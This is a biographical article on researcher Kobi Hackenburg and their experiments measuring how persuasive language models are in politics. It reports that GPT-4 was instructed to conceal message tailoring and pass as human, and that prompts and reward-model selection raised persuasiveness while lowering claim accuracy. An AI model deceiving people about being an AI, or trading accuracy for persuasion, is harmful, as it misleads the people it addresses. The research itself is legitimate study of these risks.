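# Kobi Hackenburg: education, career and research on AI persuasion

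## Education and early research on campaign language, to 2023

Kobi Hackenburg is a computational social scientist who measures how far AI systems can change what people believe and do. They are completing a doctorate at the University of Oxford and lead research on AI persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems. Most of Hackenburg's experiments concern language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write from very large amounts of text.

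Two papers account for much of the attention to Hackenburg's work. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. In a science prize interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says this work aims to make influence over humans "a measurable, governable property of AI systems".

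Hackenburg studied political science before working on AI. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) profile page *Kobi Hackenburg* lists a BA in political science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and an MSc in Politics and Communication from the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). According to LSE's *MSc Prizes*, Hackenburg won the Department of Media and Communications' 2020–21 prize for Best Overall MSc Performance, awarded for the highest overall mark. Hackenburg's dissertation, which did not win that year's dissertation prize, grew into a journal article. Hackenburg then did a second master's degree and a doctorate at the OII.

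### Moral language and the interest in persuasion

LSE published the dissertation in 2022 as *Mapping Networks of Moral Language on U.S. Presidential Primary Campaigns, 2016-2020*. It does not discuss AI persuasion, but early on it describes campaigns as "in their simplest form, an attempt to persuade a public audience". Psychologists had already found in laboratory studies that moral words can shift political opinions, but Hackenburg objected that nobody had measured the moral words that real candidates use.

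The measurement is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation also covers its opposite, so words about harm count under care and words about betrayal under loyalty. American liberals tend to respond more to care and fairness, and conservatives more to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some critics hold that all five are really judgements about harm. Hackenburg noted this objection but kept the theory, which had the practical advantage of existing, well-tested word lists.

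The theory is connected to persuasion through moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the values held by people who would normally reject it. In one experiment that Hackenburg describes, conservatives gave more support to environmental legislation after reading about dirt and impurity than after reading the usual liberal argument about danger and harm. In another, American conservatives' support for Donald Trump fell in response to a loyalty argument, the charge that he had dodged the Vietnam draft, but did not change in response to a fairness argument, the charge that he stoked prejudice. Campaigns that argue in an unfamiliar moral vocabulary can also harden people's existing views.

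Hackenburg also discussed how politicians ought to use such findings, and proposed treating moral words as "nudges", the term in behavioural economics for changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Just as a shop might nudge customers by putting fruit at eye level, a party might give certain moral words more prominence in its messages and let voters pick the framing they prefer. The proposal assumes that the words influence voters outside the laboratory, which a study of tweets cannot show.

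### From tweets to a map of the parties

The study used every tweet that the campaign accounts of 39 presidential candidates posted during the 2016 and 2020 primaries, the contests in which each party picks its nominee. Hackenburg included only candidates who had taken part in at least two official party debates: 15 Republicans and 3 Democrats from 2016, and 21 Democrats from 2020. The abstract lists a total of 139,412 tweets, but the figures for the three primaries add up to 139,401.

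To find the moral words, Hackenburg used a dictionary method. A researcher takes a list of words that stand for some quality and counts how often each occurs. The list here was the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, with 2,233 words, each under a single foundation. The candidates had used 1,167 of them. Hackenburg dropped 510 that no candidate had used often enough, with the minimum set at three, and then looked for words so common across the field that they could not tell one candidate from another. For this they gave each word a weight for each candidate:

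weight = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the candidate used the word, N is the number of candidates, and df is the number of candidates who used the word. If every candidate used it, N / df is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the word gets no weight however often it occurs. This step removed another 83 words, including "president", "family", "love", "country" and "fight", and left 574.

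Counting words ignores their context, a limitation Hackenburg acknowledges. "Clean", "food" and "drug" all count as sanctity words, so a tweet about clean energy or the price of a drug would register as an appeal to purity. All three were among the Democrats' most frequent sanctity words in 2020. But counting treats every candidate alike, and no human reader could have coded so many tweets by hand in the time a master's dissertation allows.

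Hackenburg then turned the counts into a network. Each candidate and each moral word is a point, and a line joins each candidate to every word that candidate used, with more weight for more frequent use. Candidates never connect directly, so they end up close together only if they share words. Hackenburg used a community detection algorithm, without giving it party membership, to find groups of points with more connections among themselves than to the rest. It found two groups of candidates, which matched the two parties without exception, both in 2016 alone and when Hackenburg pooled the two election years.

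The match is striking, but by removing the words that everyone used, Hackenburg had removed some of what the parties had in common, a limitation noted in the later journal article. The parties could also be told apart perfectly while still sharing a good deal of moral vocabulary. The article gives the network's modularity, a measure of how far connections fall inside groups more often than chance would predict, as 0.24 for 2016 and 0.12 for the pooled data, where zero would mean no more often than chance.

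The shares of each foundation, as percentages of all the moral words in the dissertation's final list, give a sense of the size of the gap:

| Candidates | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, 2016 | 31 | 10 | 24 | 23 | 14 |
| Democrats, 2016 | 39 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| Democrats, 2020 | 42 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 11 |

Care ranks first in every row, so the parties share a leading concern but differ in emphasis. The widest relative gaps are in fairness and authority. The Democrats' profile barely changed between the two elections, even though the party had lost the first and argued at length about its message.

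A second kind of network compared how candidates spoke within each foundation. Hackenburg measured each pair of candidates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two candidates use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Volume doesn't affect the score, so a candidate who writes "rights" 30 times and "law" 10 times matches one who writes them 300 and 100 times. For care language, the average similarity was 0.82 among Democrats in 2020 and 0.56 among Republicans in 2016. Hackenburg concluded that the foundations a party favours are also the ones its candidates discuss in the most similar ways. This holds better for Democrats than for Republicans, whose wording was most alike on fairness (0.62), the foundation they used least.

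Trump is the best example of why Hackenburg wanted a network as well as a word count. About a fifth of Trump's moral words in 2016 concerned fairness, some ten percentage points above the Republican average and level with the Democrats, so the count alone made Trump look like a Democrat. But Trump's fairness words were "dishonest", "biased", "lying", "liar" and "unfair", while the Democrats' were "rights", "justice" and "equality". The network therefore placed Trump at the edge, away from both parties. Among the 2020 Democrats, Tulsi Gabbard and Andrew Yang drifted towards the Republicans. Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg also used moral foundations that Republicans favour, but they stayed in the middle of their own party because they used words Republicans seldom did, such as "soul" (Biden) and "belonging" (Buttigieg).

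### The Centre for the Politics of Feelings and the 2023 article

Between the LSE and Oxford, Hackenburg worked as lab manager of the Centre for the Politics of Feelings in London. According to its founding announcement, the Centre was set up for interdisciplinary research on emotional politics, with funding from the NOMIS Foundation and a partnership between the University of London's School of Advanced Study and Royal Holloway (Centre for the Politics of Feelings, 2020). Hackenburg turned the dissertation into an article with two co-authors, the Centre's director, psychologist Manos Tsakiris, and William Brady of Northwestern University. At the LSE, Hackenburg had cited Brady's earlier research on how moral and emotional language spreads through social networks.

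*PNAS Nexus* published the result in June 2023 as *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* (Hackenburg, Brady and Tsakiris, 2023). According to the paper, Hackenburg conceived the research, developed the method, collected and analysed the data and wrote the paper. Brady and Tsakiris provided revisions, and Tsakiris obtained the funding. A NOMIS grant to the Centre supported Hackenburg and Tsakiris. The Centre therefore gave Hackenburg a job, funding and a senior collaborator for an existing project.

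The article keeps the dissertation's data and main findings and adds statistical tests, one of which weakens a headline claim. The differences between the parties in care, fairness, authority and sanctity were larger than chance would readily explain. The difference in loyalty was not. The abstract nevertheless lists in-group loyalty among the things that Republicans emphasise. (The number of candidates also wavers, with 39 in the text and 34 in a figure caption.)

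*Democratic and Republican presidential campaigns use fundamentally different moral rhetoric, study finds*, a NOMIS Foundation release about the article, repeats the figure of 34 and calls Hackenburg a PhD student at Oxford. That description was slightly early, since the Oxford Internet Institute lists Hackenburg as a master's student from September 2022 to September 2023 and as a doctoral student only from then on.

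A more important difficulty is that the study did not test whether moral language persuades voters. It describes what candidates wrote, and no one was asked to read the tweets or report an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless write that their findings "establish" that each party's moral language will probably be less persuasive to people from the other party. The findings alone do not establish this. The claim comes from other people's laboratory experiments and depends on the assumption that those results carry over to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues come close to admitting this when they list the laboratory basis of earlier work among their limitations and call for field studies. Hackenburg had already made the claim in almost the same words in the dissertation, while also stating that the study did not try to draw conclusions about how moral language affected the outcomes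 of the elections.

### What a persuasion experiment adds

Better text analysis would not have shown whether campaign language changes voters' views. If voters who see a lot of loyalty language are more hostile to immigration than voters who see little, the language may have made them so. Equally, people who were already hostile may follow the candidates who use it. Records of what candidates said and what voters believe are consistent with both explanations.

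A randomised experiment can separate them. The researcher randomly assigns people to a treated group, which reads the message, or a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Because assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

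In a hypothetical study, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the group shown the message averages 58, so the message's persuasive effect is 8 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this does not mean that 8 in every 100 people changed sides.

How far the 8-point difference can be trusted depends on the size of the groups. If people's opinions have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, then with 100 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1 to 15 points. With 2,500 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. Distinguishing a message worth 8 points from one worth 7 would take more people still, at least 5,000 per message. In the Falling Walls interview, Hackenburg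 gives the same reason for the size of their later studies, saying that persuasive effects are typically small, so comparing AI systems takes far more participants than experiments normally use.

Another safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publicly file a study's design and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without it, they can try several analyses and report the one that came out best, perhaps without noticing. In the dissertation, Hackenburg chose the cutoff for generic words "intuitively", after looking at a graph of the data. That is reasonable in an exploratory map of campaign language, but in a test of whether a message works, it would leave readers wondering what other cutoffs would have shown. All four experiments in the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans were preregistered.

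## Oxford and the first experiments on AI-written political messages, 2022 to 2024

Hackenburg began a one-year MSc in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) in September 2022 and went straight on to a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate. The experiments on AI started during the MSc. In July 2023 Hackenburg was generating political messages with GPT-4, then the strongest language model open to the public. According to the OII, the resulting MSc thesis became an article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

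Hackenburg does not explain in the Falling Walls interview, or in an Oxford interview from June 2024, why they turned from campaign language to AI. Their publications suggest the move was a small one. The dissertation had relied on other people's evidence that an argument works better when it appeals to the listener's values. A language model could write such an argument for anybody within seconds, and an experimenter could then assign it at random and measure its effect.

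A Clarendon Scholarship, an Oxford graduate award, funded Hackenburg's doctorate, and Helen Margetts and Scott Hale supervised it, according to the University of Toronto's announcement of Hackenburg's talk *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*. Margetts is a political scientist who studies how digital technology affects government, politics and public policy. In 2024 she also directed the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Hackenburg was a doctoral researcher in that programme alongside the DPhil. An earlier Oxford Internet Institute biography describes Hackenburg as a part-time research assistant in the Turing's Online Safety Team, helping to develop research on the safety of AI models in use. Hale was also affiliated with the Turing.

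### Microtargeting with GPT-4

Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to what the sender knows about the recipient. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Microtargeting can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and much earlier research had found that a persuasive message shifts the views of most groups by similar amounts. The most extensive test before Hackenburg's, by the psychologist Ben Tappin and colleagues, had found that targeting helped, but only on some issues.

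In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could automate the tailoring. They recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant reported their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Hackenburg and Margetts chose these partly because Tappin's study had used such attributes and partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases.

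A web application then assigned participants to groups at random. For about 64% of them, it inserted one, three, five, seven or nine of their answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote each person a tailored argument of about 200 words in real time. Another 16% read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data. A further 10% read a message tailored to the wrong attributes, to check whether accuracy mattered, and the remaining 10% were a control group who read nothing. GPT-4 was instructed to conceal the tailoring and pass as human. Each message was a single static text that the reader could not reply to.

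Each message argued for one position on one of four issues. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Issue | Generic message | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

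On average, the targeted messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, by a margin that chance could explain (P = 0.226). That P value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points either way, so targeting could still have an average advantage of a little under one point, but hardly more. On China sanctions and NATO, the generic message did better by more than chance would readily explain. There was almost no effect on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

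Including more attributes in the prompt did not help either. Each one added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically different from zero, and no single attribute worked better than the others. The one exception among the subgroups was that targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than they persuaded younger people.

Hackenburg and Margetts discussed the result of *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024) with the OII's science writer two days after publication. Hackenburg gave two possible explanations. Text-based microtargeting may not be a very effective strategy, because the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been unable to do it well in this set-up, since researchers had found that even the best models could not reliably reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic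 groups. The article adds another possible reason for GPT-4's difficulty. Training on human feedback may push a model towards the most common view within a group, so a message written for "Democrats" might sound like a stereotype to any actual Democrat.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Participants who read a correctly targeted message were only about four percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, which suggests that the tailoring was slight. But the attributes did matter on NATO, where a message built on the wrong ones had almost no effect, while a correctly targeted one moved people by more than five points. Plausibly, GPT-4 did adjust its arguments, but dropped some of the strongest general ones in the process.

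The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in a letter to *PNAS* that targeting by "simple sociodemographics" was bound to disappoint and that richer psychological characteristics would work better. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more effective than unmatched ones, which gave their argument some support. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result did not show AI targeting to be futile; they had concluded only that it was not guaranteed to work. They defended their choice of attributes on the grounds that campaigns hold data on age and party but seldom on personality. They also pointed out that several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited had not measured attitude change directly in a large randomised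 experiment. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, again found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The targeting result attracted the most attention, but the result for generic messages matters as much. A single 200-word text, which cost almost nothing to produce, moved opinion by about six points. Participants had agreed to read it, however, and Margetts noted in the interview that political messages online have to compete for attention and that "people prefer shopping to politics". Hackenburg and Margetts still considered their software potentially dangerous, so they published the data but decided to share the application's code only case by case.

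### Role-play and the political consultants

In late 2023 Hackenburg and Lujain Ibrahim, also at the OII, ran an experiment closer to the themes of the LSE dissertation. Because people may listen more readily to someone who shares their values, they tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it wrote as a fellow partisan. They also compared it with professional political consultants. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and Hackenburg and Ibrahim contributed equally to it. Tsakiris, Hackenburg's former director, obtained the funding from the same NOMIS grant as before, and Tappin, then at Royal Holloway and the Centre for the Politics of Feelings, helped to develop the method.

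Tappin became one of Hackenburg's most frequent collaborators. In LSE's *Dr Ben Tappin* (2025), Tappin recalls starting a PhD on religious belief in 2015 and switching to politics at the end of 2016, after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election. Many commentators blamed those results on propaganda and misinformation, but Tappin found the evidence unconvincing. In a 2023 experiment, Tappin and colleagues showed some people an argument against their own party leader's position and reminded some of them what that position was. The argument moved people by similar amounts with or without the reminder, which surprised Tappin, who had expected party loyalty to weaken its effect. Tappin's research had also shown that a leader's endorsement persuades people by itself. In the role-play study, GPT-4 was therefore told to avoid overt party cues, so that only the language and the arguments could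 make a difference.

The 4,955 participants were almost evenly divided between Republicans and Democrats. Those outside the control group read one message on each of three polarised issues: vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and the deportation of immigrants. Some read messages that GPT-4 wrote in the role of a partisan Democrat or Republican, some read messages it wrote without a role, and the rest read messages by consultants. Half the messages argued for the position in question and half argued against it.

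Role-play added little to the persuasiveness of GPT-4's messages. Averaged over the issues, messages in which GPT-4 imitated the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive than messages without a role when arguing for a position, and less persuasive by about the same amount when arguing against one. Chance could explain both differences. The imitation was not very convincing, since participants correctly identified the party only 46% of the time.

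GPT-4 did much better than the consultants, but only when arguing for right-leaning positions. Its role-playing messages beat theirs by 6.69 points when arguing that elections are rigged, by 5.94 when arguing against vaccine mandates and by 4.88 when arguing for deportations. On the three opposite, left-leaning positions, the gaps were under two points and not statistically significant. GPT-4 without a role showed a similar pattern.

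All eight consultants were Democrats, because Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants may have been worse at arguing for positions they did not hold, though they do not seem to have put less effort into their right-leaning messages, which were about as long as their left-leaning ones. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 equalled a small group of Democratic consultants on left-leaning messages and beat them on right-leaning ones. This is narrower than the claim in its abstract that GPT-4 can "rival and even exceed" human experts. The comparison included only 18 messages by consultants, in a format that consultants may rarely use. Each consultant also wrote alone, whereas campaigns often develop their material in teams over weeks or months.

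Readers could not tell GPT-4's messages from the consultants'. About 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, compared with 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages.

### Model size and diminishing returns

By 2024, AI companies were warning that larger models might be far more persuasive. Hackenburg's third experiment compared 24 models of very different sizes. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest whose size was public had 72 billion. The sizes of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the two leading commercial models in the study, were unknown, so Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

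The effect of model size is hard to isolate, because large models usually also receive better post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took 22 models that had not been post-trained and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions. Every model then wrote three messages on each of ten issues, 720 in all, and 25,982 Americans took part between 9 April and 17 May 2024. The researchers took the issues, along with ten human-written messages for comparison, from earlier work by Tappin, who had shown that opinions on these issues can change. Margetts and Hale were co-authors.

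A message from a model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 points. Larger models did better, according to this relation:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9, whatever the starting size. Returns therefore diminish as models grow. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, but gaining another 2.9 requires 90 billion more parameters.

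*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a June 2024 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, concluded that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This conclusion comes from direct comparisons, in which neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4-Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. It does not follow from the formula, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. The comparisons are imprecise because, under the study's allocation rules, only about 350 people read Qwen's messages, against about 2,400 for each of the two commercial models. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be nearly 3 points.

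The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), drops "scaling law" from the title and adds a comparison of five possible curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off as models grow. Extended beyond the data, it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. A power law, which keeps rising, would put the gain at up to 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the difference between 1 and 5 points could decide an election. The log-logistic curve fitted only modestly better than some of the others, and this part of the analysis was not preregistered, so the forecast that persuasiveness will level off is much less certain than the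 finding of diminishing returns.

Hackenburg and his colleagues also tried to find out why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, and the two commercial models already averaged 3. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Length, readability, emotional language and the share of moral words, the subject Hackenburg had started with at the LSE, did not predict it either. The preprint said that the score "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but the published paper calls it only a possible explanation, because the researchers had not randomly assigned these features.

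Even small models could match the human-written messages, so a persuasive model did not have to be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues had not trained any of the models to persuade, and they warned that doing so might raise the upper limit on persuasiveness. These results all describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) have since tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

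### The expectation about conversation

In the June 2024 interview, Hackenburg thought it "plausible (and perhaps even likely)" that targeting would work better in a longer exchange than in a static message, since a model would have more room to use what it knows about a person. Hackenburg also wanted to see whether, and how fast, citizens would start consulting chatbots when making up their minds about politics, because Hackenburg thought this was how language models could change politics most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later tested the expectation about targeting in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

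## The AI Security Institute and the study of persuasive conversation, 2024 to 2025

Hackenburg joined AISI in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, while continuing the Oxford doctorate. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) lists Hackenburg as a research scientist at AISI. The AI Security Institute's purpose, according to *Our Research Agenda*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

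Persuasion is one of those risks because a chatbot can argue with any number of people at once. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledges that there is little evidence of anyone using chatbots for malicious persuasion on a large scale. The institute wanted to know what makes chatbots persuasive before such misuse became widespread, so that safeguards could address risks it had measured. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) describes how persuasion fits into the institute's wider research, which also covers deception and how AI systems form relationships with users.

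AISI gave Hackenburg resources that few doctoral students have. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the main project, and the researchers used Isambard-AI, a national computing facility at the University of Bristol. At AISI, Sid Black helped train the models and Ed Saunders helped host them. In the Falling Walls interview, Hackenburg says that explaining why a model is persuasive can mean building and modifying models, which takes machine-learning expertise as much as social science.

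### The collaborators

The project had two senior authors, Christopher Summerfield and David Rand. Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford and AISI, had worked at Google DeepMind on the Habermas Machine, a system that uses the opinions of a divided group to draft statements its members can agree on. Rand, of MIT and later Cornell, had worked with Tappin on the 2023 studies of party leaders and of microtargeting. In 2024, Rand, Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook showed that a conversation with an AI could produce a lasting reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories.

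Luke Hewitt, at Stanford, had co-authored the microtargeting study and analysed a large archive of experiments that political campaigns ran on their own messages. He helped design the new experiments, train the models and analyse the data. Hause Lin, at MIT, helped host the models. Hackenburg and Tappin contributed equally and wrote the first draft, and Margetts was again a co-author.

### Three experiments on conversation

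*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. It reports three preregistered experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific. The experiments involved 42,357 people, but the participant total is 76,977 because some took part in more than one experiment.

Each participant received a political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged two to ten messages with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and answered the same questions again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants earned their full fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

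The first conversations covered ten issues from YouGov polls. For the rest, Hackenburg and colleagues assembled 697 more positions. They drew some from YouGov's topics and had GPT-4o write others, both left-leaning and right-leaning, on 15 policy areas. With so many positions, the results are unlikely to depend on a few issues on which people are unusually easy to persuade.

Some participants read a 200-word static message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, close to what Hackenburg's earlier experiments had found, and its conversations moved it 2.94 points more than that. GPT-4.5, a newer model, moved opinion by 6.9 points with the message and 3.60 points more with conversation.

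One month later, the researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment. Among respondents who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. For an initial effect of about 9 points, that would leave between 3 and 4 points.

### What made the models more persuasive

Reports of the study often mix percentage points with relative gains. The 27% increase in persuasiveness from prompting given in the abstract, for instance, is a relative gain, from 8.34 percentage points to 10.60. The table gives both, with each relative gain calculated from the starting effect beside it.

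| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of static message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 48% |
| Conversation instead of static message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |
| Ten times more computation in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | 3.14 | 36% |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
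| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report a 41% gain from talking to GPT-4o, but the gain works out to 48% when calculated from their own baseline of 6.1 points.

**Model size.** The researchers measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. To isolate its effect, they gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. A curve that could level off did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line, so the researchers found no clear sign of the ceiling that the static-message study had suggested.

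Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), although outside estimates suggest both are much larger. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably had the same initial training. When the researchers included the versions they had modified themselves, the gap between the two GPT-4o versions was 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 they projected from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the gap to post-training, although OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed.

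The conclusion that size matters less than post-training applies to future gains from models that are already large. Among the uniformly trained models, the largest used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, that difference amounts to nearly 7 points, more than any other change in the table.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of post-training Meta's open Llama models to be more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

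The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This selection, which left the persuading model itself unchanged, added 2.32 points for the Llama models but much less for commercial ones, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

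According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 GPT-4o. The abstract's figure of 51% for post-training probably comes from this result. Hackenburg took it as evidence that small, widely available models could become as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. But the reward model was itself built on GPT-4o and trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. Anyone copying the method would need a comparable reward model and comparable data, which are harder to get than a small model.

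In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly chosen sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, or to use "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens at length before arguing. The most effective set told it to present plenty of facts and evidence.

Moral reframing, which had interested Hackenburg at the LSE, and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for human persuaders, for example if people doubt that a machine can empathise with them.

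The researchers tested three ways of personalising the models' messages. They put the participant's initial opinion and written explanation into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such data, or gave the data to the reward model. The second and third methods also used characteristics such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

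The new result offers little support for Hackenburg's 2024 expectation that conversation would make targeting more effective. Personalisation had a reliable effect this time, but at 0.43 points it was too small for the 2024 experiment, with about a ninth as many participants, to have detected. Targeting may therefore have been just as effective in static messages. The comparison also leaves part of Hackenburg's idea untested, because even a model without personal data could adjust its arguments to what the participant wrote during the conversation. The experiment measured only the value of knowing things about people in advance.

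### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues explain most of these differences by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The reward model also increased the number of claims, mostly in the models whose persuasiveness it improved most. The researchers estimated that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial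 models.

This is good evidence that the number of claims and persuasiveness are correlated, but it does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, which depended on the prompt. An instruction to use facts might also make a model sound more expert or organise its case better. Hackenburg's 2026 contests between AI and human experts tested the effect of the claims more directly by limiting how much and how fast the AI could write.

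When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings again correlated closely with the fact-checkers' (0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points.

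Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so Hackenburg and Margetts's summary that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate is too broad. The loss of accuracy came with particular methods of increasing persuasion. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points and left persuasion about the same.

The study does not show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Rand's explanation, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that a model that has to produce a great many facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones. The AI Security Institute says this is possible but needs more research. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods are more persuasive by telling the largest Llama model to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share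 of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points, so the test was weak. They also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. A stronger test would randomly assign people true or false claims while keeping the number and style of claims the same.

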